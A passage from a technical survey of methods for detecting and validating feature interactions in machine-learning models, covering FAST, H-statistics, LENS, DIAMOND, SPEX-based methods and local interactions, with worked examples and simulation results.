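The simplest way to set a cutoff is to fit GA2Ms with different numbers of FAST's top pairs and keep the number that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) compares EBMs with zero to nine pairs. Including all nine improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.4%, and the paper concludes that a lender can sometimes leave out all interactions.

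This method works well for deciding whether interactions matter to accuracy. It is much less reliable for deciding which interactions are real. Gao and Sun tested it on 20,000 rows with 50 independent features and the function

F(x) = 1.5x₀x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.75x₄x₅ + sin x₆ + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈,

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They let the held-out loss choose between 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 pairs. In each of 20 runs it chose 20. The list always contained the three true pairs, and the other 17, or 85%, were false.

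The problem is the stopping rule, since any list of 20 pairs must contain at least 17 false ones when only three are true. Held-out loss falls whenever a term improves predictions, whether or not that term represents an interaction. Of the false pairs, 83% contained one feature with a main effect, such as x₇. The additive model had not fitted that feature's curve perfectly, and the pair term corrected some of the remaining error.

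### Refitting on data without interactions

Friedman and Popescu ask how large a score would be if there were no interactions, and they answer by simulation:

1. Fit an additive model to the data. In RuleFit, this means using only trees with two end nodes.
2. Create artificial outcomes by adding the additive model's residuals, in shuffled order, to its predictions.
3. Fit the full model to the artificial outcomes with the same settings as before, and compute the H-statistic of every pair.
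4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the original scores with the artificial ones.

For yes-or-no outcomes, step 2 draws each outcome at random with the probability that the additive model predicts. The features keep their real values, so false interactions caused by correlated features also appear in the artificial scores. In their examples, Friedman and Popescu use ten refits and plot how far each score exceeds its artificial average, next to the standard deviation of the artificial scores.

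Ten refits give a rough visual check, but a formal test of many pairs needs far more. With B refits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which happens when the original score beats every artificial one. A test of 1,225 pairs must also allow for the pairs that pass by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction does this by keeping the k pairs with the smallest p-values if the largest of those is at most

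0.05k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)),

where m is the number of pairs and k is as large as possible. This holds the false discovery rate, the average false discovery proportion over repeated analyses, to at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. For m = 1,225 and k = 3, the limit is about 0.000016, which takes about 63,000 refits. Gao and Sun estimate that this would take five days on one graphics processor. When they used 100 refits, the test kept no pair in any of 440 runs.

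They then assumed that the artificial scores follow a normal distribution, which allows smaller p-values. With 10 features, this worked fairly well, finding all three true pairs in a list that was 11% false. With 50 features, the list grew to 74 pairs, 96% of them false. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features. The H-statistic for such a pair is a ratio of two numbers close to zero, so it varies a lot from one refit to the next. Using interaction energy instead of the H-statistic in the same refits might work better, but Gao and Sun did not test this.

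### Requiring a second model to reproduce the pattern

LENS, the method that Gao and Sun propose, replaces the refits with one additional model trained on separate data. It has five steps:

1. Split the rows into three parts. Train a discovery model on one part and a confirmation model on another, using the same algorithm, and set the third part aside.
2. Rank the pairs by their interaction energy in the discovery model, and keep the table of non-additive remainders behind each energy.
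3. Compute the same table for the confirmation model, using rows from the third part as the background.
4. Measure how much of the first table the second one reproduces, and test whether this is significantly above a minimum.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all pairs.

For step 4, LENS multiplies the two tables cell by cell, averages the products, and divides by the average of the first table's squared values. The result, θ, is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if the second has none of the first's pattern.

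In the small table, x₂ adds 60 in the third row and 20 in the other two, so the interaction energy is 88.9. If x₂ adds the 60 in the first row instead in the confirmation model, the energy is also 88.9, but θ is −0.5 and the pair fails. The pair is strong in both models but has a different pattern in each, which often happens when both fit noise. When a variant of LENS required only that the interaction be strong in both models, about half of the pairs it listed were false on the function with three true pairs.

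The reproduced strength is θ times the square root of the energy. It must exceed the largest of three quantities:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model;
- a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions.

In the French insurance data, the interaction between vehicle age and brand has a strength of 0.151 on the log of the claim rate. The three quantities are 0.038, 0.010 and 0.012, so the pair must reproduce at least the largest, 0.038. It reproduces 0.118, with a standard error of 0.0002. With so many rows, the significance level hardly matters. On simulated data, changing it from 1% to 20% altered none of the lists.

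The 2% floor removes mistakes that both models share, such as the three-leaf tree's. Gao and Sun ran LENS on neural networks trained on data with no interactions. Without the floor, it kept 403 of the 1,225 pairs on average, because the two networks had made nearly the same tiny errors. With the floor, it kept none. The typical false pattern was 0.16% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for the true pairs in the other simulation.

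Choosing the floor means judging how large an interaction must be to matter. Gao and Sun chose 2% because it was the smallest value they tried that gave clean lists in pilot runs. An analyst can instead base the floor on the application. In a motor tariff, for example, a floor of 0.01 on the log scale keeps only interactions that change claim rates by about 1% or more.

LENS and the refits both require training new models with the same algorithm, so auditors can't use them on a vendor's model that they can only query. But an auditor of one fixed model doesn't need to know whether its interactions would recur in another, because the model contains them either way. The auditor only has to set a minimum interaction energy, based on how large an interaction must be to matter.

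### Artificial features as a control

Another approach is to add fake features and see how high they score. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, a method that creates a "knockoff" of each feature. A knockoff is an artificial column that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but adds no information about the outcome. DIAMOND trains one model on the real and artificial columns together. Pairs that contain a knockoff show how high a false pair can score, so DIAMOND can estimate what share of the pairs above any cutoff are false, and the user chooses what share to accept.

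The method works only if real pairs that don't interact get scores similar to those of knockoff pairs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that this fails when the scores include main effects, which real features have and knockoffs don't. DIAMOND therefore removes main effects from the scores. On ten simulated functions with 30 features, it kept the false discovery rate below the 20% target for every type of model tested. Badly made knockoffs didn't push the rate above the target, but they did reduce the number of true pairs found. DIAMOND also tends to overestimate the share of false pairs among those it keeps, so it found fewer true pairs than the target would allow.

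DIAMOND can also report a pair of features that interact only through a third. In data on fruit-fly embryos, it ranked the proteins Twist and Zeste among its top pairs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found no direct evidence that the two interact, but explained the result by other proteins that interact with both.

### The methods on simulated data

The table below gives Gao and Sun's results for 20,000 rows and 50 features, averaged over 20 runs. One dataset has no interactions, one has the three true pairs of the function above, and one has the single true pair x₀x₁ plus the copies x₂ and x₃.

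| Method | No interactions: runs that report a pair | Three true pairs: length of list | Three true pairs: false share | Three true pairs: share found | Correlated copies: false share | Correlated copies: true pair found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 10% | 3.0 | 1% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 90% | 4.0 | 18% | 93% | 35% | 55% |
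| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 3.6 | 14% | 93% | 12% | 20% |
| FAST, held-out loss | 30% | 20.0 | 85% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| H-statistic, 100 refits | 100% | 73.5 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

With three true pairs, DIAMOND's false share is below its 20% target. Without interactions, every reported pair is false, so a method that meets the target can report pairs in at most 20% of runs. DIAMOND reported pairs in 65% to 90% of runs. In 96% of its false pairs with XGBoost, both features had main effects. The fitted model had represented a small part of these effects as an interaction, as in the tree example, which could not happen with the knockoffs because they had no main effects. DIAMOND's lower false share on the correlated data overstates its accuracy, because it often missed the true pair and an empty list counts as 0% false.

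*iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) presents an interaction test that leaves features out. One version refits the model without one feature, without the other and without both, and compares the prediction errors with the full model's. On the data with three true pairs, this version reported 399 pairs, 98% of them false. The four fits differ slightly by chance, and the test counted many of those differences as interactions.

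The data favor LENS somewhat, because Gao and Sun designed them and chose the floor using similar pilot runs. Their tests on ten functions from earlier research are more independent. In those tests, LENS reported no false pairs but found only 62% of the true ones with XGBoost and 66% with neural networks. FAST found 90% of the true pairs, but 51% of the pairs it listed were false. DIAMOND found about 30%, and 7% to 10% of the pairs it listed were false.

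Most of the pairs that LENS missed are very weak. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 have a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and nearly all of these come from splitting a larger interaction into pairs. Among the other 64, LENS found 91% with XGBoost and all of them with neural networks, while DIAMOND found 45% to 47%. The 2% threshold favours LENS because it equals LENS's floor. With a threshold of 1%, LENS found 76% to 81% of the remaining pairs and DIAMOND found 38%.

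### Whether a proxy pair is an error

On the correlated data, LENS with XGBoost nearly always reported the true pair and two proxies, hence the 67% false share. The proxies are errors if the claim is about the data-generating process, but not if it is about the trained model, which uses the copies, or about XGBoost as an algorithm, which learned the proxies again from separate data.

FAST's proxies are harder to defend because FAST ranked these pairs from the labels. Its list therefore describes only the data-generating process, and the proxies are errors in that description.

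Raising the floor from 2% to 10% made LENS with XGBoost drop nearly all the proxies, but also 84% of the stronger true pairs in the ten earlier functions. Gao and Sun suggest confirming interactions with a different type of model, such as a neural network to check XGBoost. They expect this to remove proxies, along with any true interaction that only one of the two algorithms can represent, but they have not tested it.

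### French motor insurance

The largest real dataset that Gao and Sun analysed has 678,013 French motor policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. They trained XGBoost on claim counts, adjusted for how long each policy ran, and tested interactions on the log of the claim rate. They repeated the analysis on five random splits, each of which held out a fifth of the policies for testing and divided the rest into the three parts that LENS needs.

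The selected pairs were added to an additive model to test how useful they are. Each pair's term was its table from the discovery model multiplied by one fitted coefficient. The table below gives the Poisson deviance, which measures the error in predicted claim counts on the test policies. Lower is better.

| Pairs added to the additive model | Number of pairs | Test deviance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3128 |
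| Seven strongest by energy | 7 | 0.3108 |
| Selected by LENS | 12 on average | 0.3095 |
| All | 36 | 0.3091 |
| XGBoost, for comparison | – | 0.3055 |

Adding all 36 pairs reduces the deviance by 0.0037, and adding the 12 pairs from LENS reduces it by 0.0033, or 90% as much. The LENS pairs predicted better than an equal number of the strongest pairs in every split, so their gain does not come only from having more than seven pairs. Some strong pairs, including two that involve region, mostly failed to replicate, while some weak ones replicated. For example, the pair of brand and fuel type ranked only 20th on average, but the confirmation model reproduced 99% of its pattern. Even all 36 pairs close only about half of the gap to XGBoost, so pairs in this form do not fully explain its accuracy.

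Eleven pairs appeared on the list in at least four of the five splits. They include all eight pairs that either of two earlier actuarial studies reported, and three that neither did. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the interactions exist in the true claim process.

The number of pairs LENS keeps also depends on the amount of data. With only 20,000 policies for each model, XGBoost had a higher deviance than the additive model (0.3173 against 0.3159). LENS still extracted 6.6 pairs on average, and adding them reduced the additive model's deviance to 0.3132. Adding all 36 pairs reduced it only to 0.3143, because many of their patterns were noise. Because the data is split, LENS has only a third of the rows for confirming interactions, so it loses the weaker ones first.

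On two credit datasets with 253 feature pairs each, XGBoost did no better than an additive model. LENS kept an average of two pairs on one dataset, which left the loss unchanged, and five on the other, which reduced it slightly. Adding all 253 pairs made predictions worse on both. The selected pairs also changed a lot from split to split, so an analyst who ran LENS only once on such data should not treat them as established.

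## Joint effects of three or more features

FAST, interaction energy, LENS and DIAMOND all score two features at a time. If an effect depends on three features together, the pairwise scores may reflect only part of it, or none.

### The product x₁x₂x₃

Suppose a model predicts F(x) = x₁x₂x₃ from independent features that are each equally likely to be −1 or +1. The left half of the table below gives the model's predictions for each combination of x₁ and x₂, and their mean over x₃. In the right half, x₃ is 0 or 1 instead.

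| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ = −1 | x₃ = +1 | Mean | x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +½ |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +½ |

In the left half, the partial dependence of x₁ and x₂ is zero in every cell, and by symmetry the same holds for the other two pairs. Each pair therefore has an interaction energy of 0 and an H² of 0/0. The features still interact in pairs, since for any fixed x₃ the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. But the pattern at x₃ = +1 is the opposite of the pattern at x₃ = −1, so averaging over x₃ cancels them.

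FAST fails for the same reason. An additive model cannot fit any of the target, so the residuals equal the target and average zero in every quadrant. Apart from chance differences, the three pairs score no higher than pairs of irrelevant features.

A greedy tree has no useful first or second cut because the mean in each node stays at zero until the tree has split on all three features. If a path's first two cuts use two different features picked at random from 50, both are among the right three with probability 3/50 × 2/49, or about 1 in 400. Only about 123 of RuleFit's 333 trees are large enough to hold a three-feature rule, so a run may well produce no useful one.

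The cancellation happens because Gao and Sun compute a separate table for each row of data and average the tables before squaring. Squaring each row's table first would give (x₁, x₂) an energy of 1 instead of 0, but the analyst would still have to find out which third feature reverses the pattern.

### When pairs reveal part of a larger set

Suppose y = x₁x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are −1 or 1, x₃ is 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. Averaged over x₃, y is ½ when x₁ and x₂ match and −½ when they differ, so FAST and interaction energy both detect this pair. Neither detects that x₃ is involved, because the tables of average y for (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₃) are zero everywhere. A GA2M with a term for x₁ and x₂ explains half of the variance, and ranking the pairs again on its residuals finds nothing more. A greedy tree has no useful first split, because no feature has a main effect.

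If the features are independent, the table for x₁ and x₂ is x₁x₂ times the mean of x₃. If x₃ is +1 in 60% of rows and −1 in the rest, its mean is 0.2, and the pair's energy is 0.04, or 4% of the variance. A pair ranking can therefore detect two factors of a product only when the mean of the remaining factor is far enough from zero. The table below divides the variance of x₁x₂x₃ into main effects, pairs and the joint effect of all three features. Features are −1 or +1 unless listed as 0 or 1, and all values are equally likely.

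| Features coded 0 or 1 | Main effects | Pairs | All three | Pairs that a ranking can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |
| x₃ | 0% | 50% | 50% | (x₁, x₂) |
| x₂, x₃ | 25% | 50% | 25% | (x₁, x₂), (x₁, x₃) |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 43% | 43% | 14% | All three |

Finding interactions between all three pairs of features does not prove a three-feature interaction. For example, the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ has all three pairwise interactions but no three-feature interaction.

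Correlation can also give a feature in the product a main effect. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the main effect of x₁ is ρx₁. A tree can then reduce its error by splitting on x₁ first. This doesn't help FAST detect the interaction, because the additive model removes that main effect and the residuals still average zero for every pair of features.

### Rules with three or more conditions

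A rule can contain any number of features, so RuleFit can represent joint effects of three or more features, which a GA2M cannot. If all features are 0 or 1, x₁x₂x₃ in the last row of the table above is a rule, since it equals 1 only when all three features are 1. Only 14% of its variance comes from the joint effect of all three. For a rule with l independent conditions, each true for half the rows, this share is 1/(2ˡ − 1), which is 3% for five conditions.

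The important rule for x₁, x₂ and x₃ in Friedman and Popescu's artificial data has conditions that hold for 60%, 50% and 50% of rows. Main effects make up 47% of the rule's variance, pairwise interactions 41% and the three-feature interaction 12%. Because main effects and pairwise interactions make up most of the variance, trees find such rules easily, and the rule's high importance is little indication of how strong the three-feature interaction is.

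As with pairs, other rules can cancel the joint part of a three-feature rule. Suppose one rule adds 2 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all high, and another adds 2 when x₁ and x₂ are high and x₃ is low. Together they add 2 whenever x₁ and x₂ are high, so x₃ has no effect. If all the three-feature rules use the same cuts, the analyst can check for cancellation by adding the coefficients of those with an even number of "low" conditions and subtracting the coefficients of those with an odd number. Here the result is 2 − 2 = 0, so there is no interaction of order three.

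### The three-feature H-statistic

When cuts differ, partial dependence gives a more general test. Friedman and Popescu show that, without a joint effect, the partial dependence on three features is a sum of functions of pairs and single features. Their statistic measures the departure from that sum:

H²ⱼₖₗ = Σ [Fⱼₖₗ − Fⱼₖ − Fⱼₗ − Fₖₗ + Fⱼ + Fₖ + Fₗ]² / Σ Fⱼₖₗ².

Each F is the partial dependence on the features in its subscript, shifted to average zero, and the sums run over the rows of data. The single-feature terms are added back because subtracting the three pairwise terms removes each main effect twice. In the example where every feature is −1 or +1, all terms except the first are zero, so H² is 1. If x₃ takes the values 0 and 1 instead, H² is ½.

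In Friedman and Popescu's artificial data, the pair statistics showed x₁ interacting with x₂ and x₃. This could mean two separate pairwise interactions or a joint effect of all three features, so they computed the three-feature statistic for x₁ and x₂ with each of x₃ to x₁₀. Only the statistic for x₃ was clearly higher than in models refit to data without interactions, which is correct because the data were generated with a joint effect of x₁, x₂ and x₃.

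The test was fairly easy because the true term is a product of three exponentials, which are always positive, so it also produces an interaction in every pair. For the balanced product, the pair statistics would detect nothing, but the statistic for one feature against all the others together would still work. It is 1 for each of the three features, because the partial dependence on that feature alone and the partial dependence on all the others are both zero. An analyst who finds features that interact with something, but with no single partner, should therefore test triples of those features. This works only if the model has learned the product, which is hard for greedy trees.

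Testing every triple takes a lot of computation. With 12 values per feature and 3,000 rows, one triple takes 5.2 million predictions, and the 19,600 triples of 50 features take about 100 billion. At the speed Gao and Sun report, this would take four hours. As with pairs, a triple with almost no effect on the predictions can have an H² of 1.

### Möbius, Shapley and Banzhaf terms

A second family of methods explains one prediction at a time by masking features, for instance by replacing them with a baseline value. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their values. Suppose a model with three features A, B and C gives these outputs:

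| Features left unmasked | Output |
|---|---|
| None, B, C, or B and C | 0 |
| A, or A and C | 2 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

The Möbius term of a set T, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is what T adds beyond all its smaller subsets:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over all subsets S of T,

where |T| is the number of features in T. Feature A has a term of 2, A and B together have 6 − 2 = 4, and all three have 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. Every other term is zero.

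The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices of a feature set T include part of the Möbius term of every larger set S that contains T. The Shapley index divides that term by |S| − |T| + 1, and the Banzhaf index divides it by 2^(|S| − |T|).

| Set | Möbius | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A, B | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| A, C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B, C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
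| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The Banzhaf index for A and B is 7, the average of their joint effect with C masked (6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4) and with C present (12 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 10). In larger sets, Banzhaf weights all combinations of the other features equally, while Shapley gives the same total weight to each possible number of unmasked others. For a pair, the two indices first differ when four features act together. For single features, the Shapley values add up to the full output of 12, and the Banzhaf values add up to 10.5.

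An index of 3 for A and C therefore does not show that these two features have a joint effect without B. The Möbius terms show directly whether they do, but these terms are sensitive to noise, because the term for a set of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs.

The baseline also affects which interactions the method detects. In a row where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all +1, if masked features are set to their mean of 0, the output is 1 only when all three features are unmasked. Each pair then has a Banzhaf index of ½, although its partial dependence is zero. The method finds the pairs by querying the model at 0, a value the features never take.

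### SPEX

Computing these terms for every set soon becomes impossible. Among 100 features there are about 79 million sets of up to five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, recover the important ones without trying them all. They write the output as a Fourier sum over sets,

v(S) = Σ F(T) (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

The last factor is +1 if S contains an even number of the features in T and −1 if it contains an odd number. This factor is a product of ±1 values, so the balanced x₁x₂x₃ is a single term of this sum when masking switches a feature between −1 and +1. The Banzhaf index of T is (−2)^|T| F(T), so F(T) = −0.75 for T = {A, B, C} in the example above.

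SPEX assumes that only a few F(T) are large and that their sets are small. It proceeds as follows:

1. Build 256 masks by combining eight random masks in every possible way, and query the model on each.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 sums, and each F(T) falls into exactly one of them. Because large terms are rare, many sums contain at most one.
3. Switch a chosen group of features from masked to unmasked, or the reverse, in all 256 masks, and query again. The sign of F(T) flips if the group contains an odd number of T's features. For T = {2, 5}, switching features 2 and 7 flips the sign, while switching 2 and 5 does not.
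4. Repeat step 3 with other groups, and read off T from the pattern of signs. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so small terms in the same sum can corrupt some signs without preventing recovery. In the basic version, the number of wrong signs plus the size of T can be at most five.
5. Do all this with three independent sets of random masks. Subtract each recovered term from the sums that contain it, which may uncover further terms, and continue until no new ones appear.

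SPEX takes roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n queries for n features, or 25,500 for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000. The masks don't depend on earlier results, so the queries can run in parallel. SPEX can find the joint effect of a set of features even if the pairs within it have no effect of their own.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on language models from 2024 and earlier, treating words or sentences as features. They measured how much of the variation in output the recovered terms explained under new random masks, and SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This was one example, but on shorter contexts SPEX also recovered more of the annotated sentences than other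 interaction indices.

In another test, GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. Single-feature SHAP values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-word interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the wording of the familiar puzzle.

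### Growing large sets from small ones

SPEX needs too many queries for a slow model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold by relying on hierarchy, the tendency of interactions among many features to come with interactions among subsets of those features. They took the strongest terms that SPEX had found in a sentiment model and an image-captioning model, and removed one feature at a time from each term. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets of features were also among the strongest terms.

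ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the answers, and computes the trees' Fourier terms exactly. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set. For 100 features, the experiments would use between 1,300 and 5,300 queries. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX explained 15% to 25% more of the variation in output than a lasso on single features. It was as faithful as SPEX in a third of the time on the sentiment model and a fifth of the time on the image model.

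Butler and colleagues also treated 96 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, components that pass information between words, as features. They measured the model's accuracy on history questions after switching off random subsets of the heads. Testing 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours, at 1.7 seconds each. When they pruned the model, keeping the heads they selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected with the lasso or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, mattered more in the later layers.

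ProxySPEX's use of boosted trees explains both why it needs fewer model queries than SPEX and why it can miss some interactions. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with features of −1 or +1, a tree can reduce the error by splitting on x₁, then x₂, then x₃. Without the first two terms, no first split reduces the error. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on simulated functions made of ten random five-feature terms with no smaller terms. ProxySPEX therefore has the same weakness as RuleFit on the balanced product, which SPEX avoids.

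Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, use hierarchy to limit the search. They train a neural network, score its interactions, and consider a larger set only if more than half of its subsets score above a threshold. The sets that pass become terms of an additive model, each with its own small network. Adding triples selected this way to NODE-GAM, an existing additive model with pairs, reduced the mean squared error on California house prices from 0.222 to 0.175. But on household appliance energy data, the error of Enouen and Liu's networks rose from 0.718 with single features to 0.763 with pairs and 0.808 with triples.

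Iterative random forests, which Basu, Kumbier and colleagues introduced in 2018, refit a random forest several times, each time favouring the features that mattered in the previous forest. The method then searches for sets of features that repeatedly occur together on decision paths across resampled datasets. In data on fruit-fly embryos, 16 of the 20 pairs of proteins that it found stable were already known to interact physically. It also identified larger sets of proteins as candidates for laboratory tests. The method still grows its trees greedily, one split at a time.

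In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) build sets of interacting pixels from pairs, reasoning that every subset of an interaction also interacts. They avoid the cancellation by measuring pairs at the image being explained. For x₁x₂x₃, the mixed second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which is never zero at an actual row. But H-Sets keeps only derivatives above a positive threshold, so it would miss this pair wherever x₃ is −1. It also needs access to the model's derivatives.

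### TabDistill

TabDistill, the method of Jia and colleagues, applies SPEX to ordinary tables of data:

1. Give the labelled data to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes the labelled rows as input and predicts new ones without being trained on the dataset.
2. For each row, mask different combinations of features and record TabPFN's predictions, using up to 500 queries per row.
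3. Use SPEX to find the important sets in each row, with a nominal limit of three features per set, and convert the Fourier terms to Faith-Banzhaf indices. These are the Möbius terms of the closest approximation that uses only sets up to that limit.
4. Pool the sets from all rows and count how often each occurs.
5. Pass the k most frequent sets to an EBM as its interaction terms.

The EBM can use interactions among three features, which FAST cannot detect. For used Fiat 500 prices, for example, the list of interactions included one among longitude, latitude and car model. In benchmarks, the resulting models generally ranked ahead of those with interactions from FAST or RuleFit.

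These benchmarks barely test SPEX's ability to search many features, because every dataset had fewer than ten. Nine features have only 512 possible masks, so 500 queries cover nearly all of them. The number of queries also grows with the number of rows, and a dataset of 2,000 rows needs up to a million masked predictions.

Jia and colleagues ran a separate simulation to test whether TabPFN can learn joint effects that do not appear in any smaller set of the features. They used 15 features and 400 training rows, and generated targets from a constant, noise and at most two Fourier terms of up to three features each. TabPFN predicted these targets well, and did particularly well relative to the other models. One of those, an EBM with default settings, has no three-feature terms and so could not have fitted a balanced triple. The result supports distilling TabPFN, but the simulation did not test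 the remaining steps.

An auditor can replace TabPFN with the black box under study, because SPEX needs only predictions. Jia and colleagues warn that spurious interactions in TabPFN can carry over to the list.

The counting in step 4 does not account for effect size. A weak set that appears in most rows ranks above a strong one that appears in 5% of them, so TabDistill can drop an interaction that has a large effect on a small group.

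## Interactions confined to part of the data

Like TabDistill's counts, scores that average over the whole dataset can rank a large effect on a few rows below a small effect on every row.

### How averaging shrinks a local effect

Suppose a model adds 10 to its prediction when two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are both in the top 5% of their values. In a dataset of 6,400 rows, that is 16 rows. Removing the row and column means from the pair's partial dependence leaves:

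| | x₂ in the bottom 95% | x₂ in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ in the bottom 95% | +0.025 | −0.475 |
| x₁ in the top 5% | −0.475 | +9.025 |

Interaction energy is the sum of the squares of these values, each weighted by its cell's share of the data. The corner cell has a weight of 0.0025, so the energy is only 0.226. A 2-by-2 checkerboard that moves every prediction by 0.5 has an energy of 0.25 and ranks higher.

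For an effect of size d that covers a share p of one feature's values and a share q of the other's,

energy = d² × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

If both shares are 1%, the square root of the energy is about 0.01d. LENS requires a reproduced strength of at least 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. It would therefore drop this interaction unless d were at least twice that standard deviation, even if a second model reproduced the pattern exactly.

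The grid adds another error. With 12 quantiles per numeric feature, each grid point represents about 8% of the values. If a point falls in the top 5%, the energy overstates the size of the region, and if none does, the energy is zero.

An interaction is local when the largest cell of its table is large relative to the square root of its energy. This ratio is 1 for the checkerboard and 19 for the corner effect.

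### A rule for five neighbourhoods

Friedman and Popescu applied RuleFit to house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods. Two of the rules are almost equally important, although one covers 23 times as many neighbourhoods as the other. The coefficients are in thousands of dollars of median home value.

| Rule | Coefficient | Support | Importance | Importance where the rule is true | Importance where it is false |
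|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS < 1.40 and PTRATIO > 17.9 and LSTAT < 10.5 | 10.1 | 0.0099 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| RM > 6.62 and NOX < 0.67 | 2.26 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

DIS measures distance to employment centres, PTRATIO is the number of pupils per teacher, LSTAT is the percentage of lower-status residents, RM is the number of rooms, and NOX is the concentration of nitric oxide, a pollutant. The first rule describes five neighbourhoods, two in Back Bay and three in Beacon Hill.

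RuleFit's importance formula gives 10.1 × √(0.0099 × 0.9901) = 1.00 for the first rule and 2.26 × √(0.23 × 0.77) = 0.95 for the second. These two numbers alone don't show that the first rule adds $10,100 to the predicted value of a few neighbourhoods.

The last two columns use another formula from the same paper, |a| × |r(x) − s|, where a is the coefficient, s is the support, and r(x) is 1 if the rule is true for row x and 0 otherwise. It gives the size of the change in one prediction when the rule is removed and the intercept is adjusted. Analysts can average it over any group of rows. In Friedman and Popescu's artificial data, the eight relevant features are about equally important overall, but x₁, x₂ and x₃ dominate the highest 10% of predictions.

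The lasso makes it hard for a rare rule to enter the model. The penalty is 4.5 times as large for the first rule, which covers five rows, as for the second, which covers 116, although the two are about equally important. With squared-error loss, a rule enters only if the residuals of its rows add up to more than a fixed amount set by λ, so five rows need an average residual about 23 times as large as 116 rows do. For the housing data, Friedman and Popescu used a loss that also limits the influence of the largest tenth of the residuals, which makes it even harder for a rare rule to enter. The penalty protects against noise, since an average over five rows is much less reliable than one over 116.

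The trees must also produce the rule before the lasso can select it. Each tree here was fitted to about 235 of the 506 neighbourhoods, which include 2.3 of the five on average. With 5,000 rows and RuleFit's usual subsample of 524, a tree's sample would include an average of only 0.5 of five such rows.

### Why the test found no three-feature interaction

The first rule has three conditions, but Friedman and Popescu found no evidence of a three-feature interaction involving LSTAT. Their H-statistics showed only that LSTAT interacts with DIS and with NOX.

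Both results can hold because much of the rule's effect appears in the pair of DIS and LSTAT. Another rule requires PTRATIO to exceed 19.4 and has a support of 41%, so at least 41% of neighbourhoods meet the first rule's weaker condition, PTRATIO > 17.9. The first rule therefore adds at least 0.41 × 10.1 = 4.1 to the partial dependence of DIS and LSTAT where both are low. Friedman and Popescu's plot shows house values rising sharply there. Only the part of the effect that changes with PTRATIO can count as a three-feature interaction, and other rules may cancel some of it.

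The statistic also divides by the total variation of the three-feature surface, which includes the main effect of LSTAT. The linear term for LSTAT is 2.8 times as important as the rule, so it has nearly eight times the variance. The statistic must then stand out from its values in models refitted to data without interactions, which is difficult for an effect that rests on five rows. The high values in the five neighbourhoods are therefore compatible with the test result, but the rule doesn't prove that all three conditions are needed to explain them.

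### What FAST's bins do to a small cell

The corner effect also shows how FAST can miss a local interaction. With 8 bins per feature, the top bin holds 12.5% of the values, and the corner cell holds 100 of the 6,400 rows. Only 16 of these rows have the effect of 10, so the cell's mean is 1.6, or 1.2 after the additive model has accounted for the small main effects.

The best cuts isolate this corner cell and reduce the squared error by 196. The interaction accounts for 1,444, so FAST captures 14% of it. With 20 bins, a boundary falls exactly at the top 5%, and FAST captures the whole interaction.

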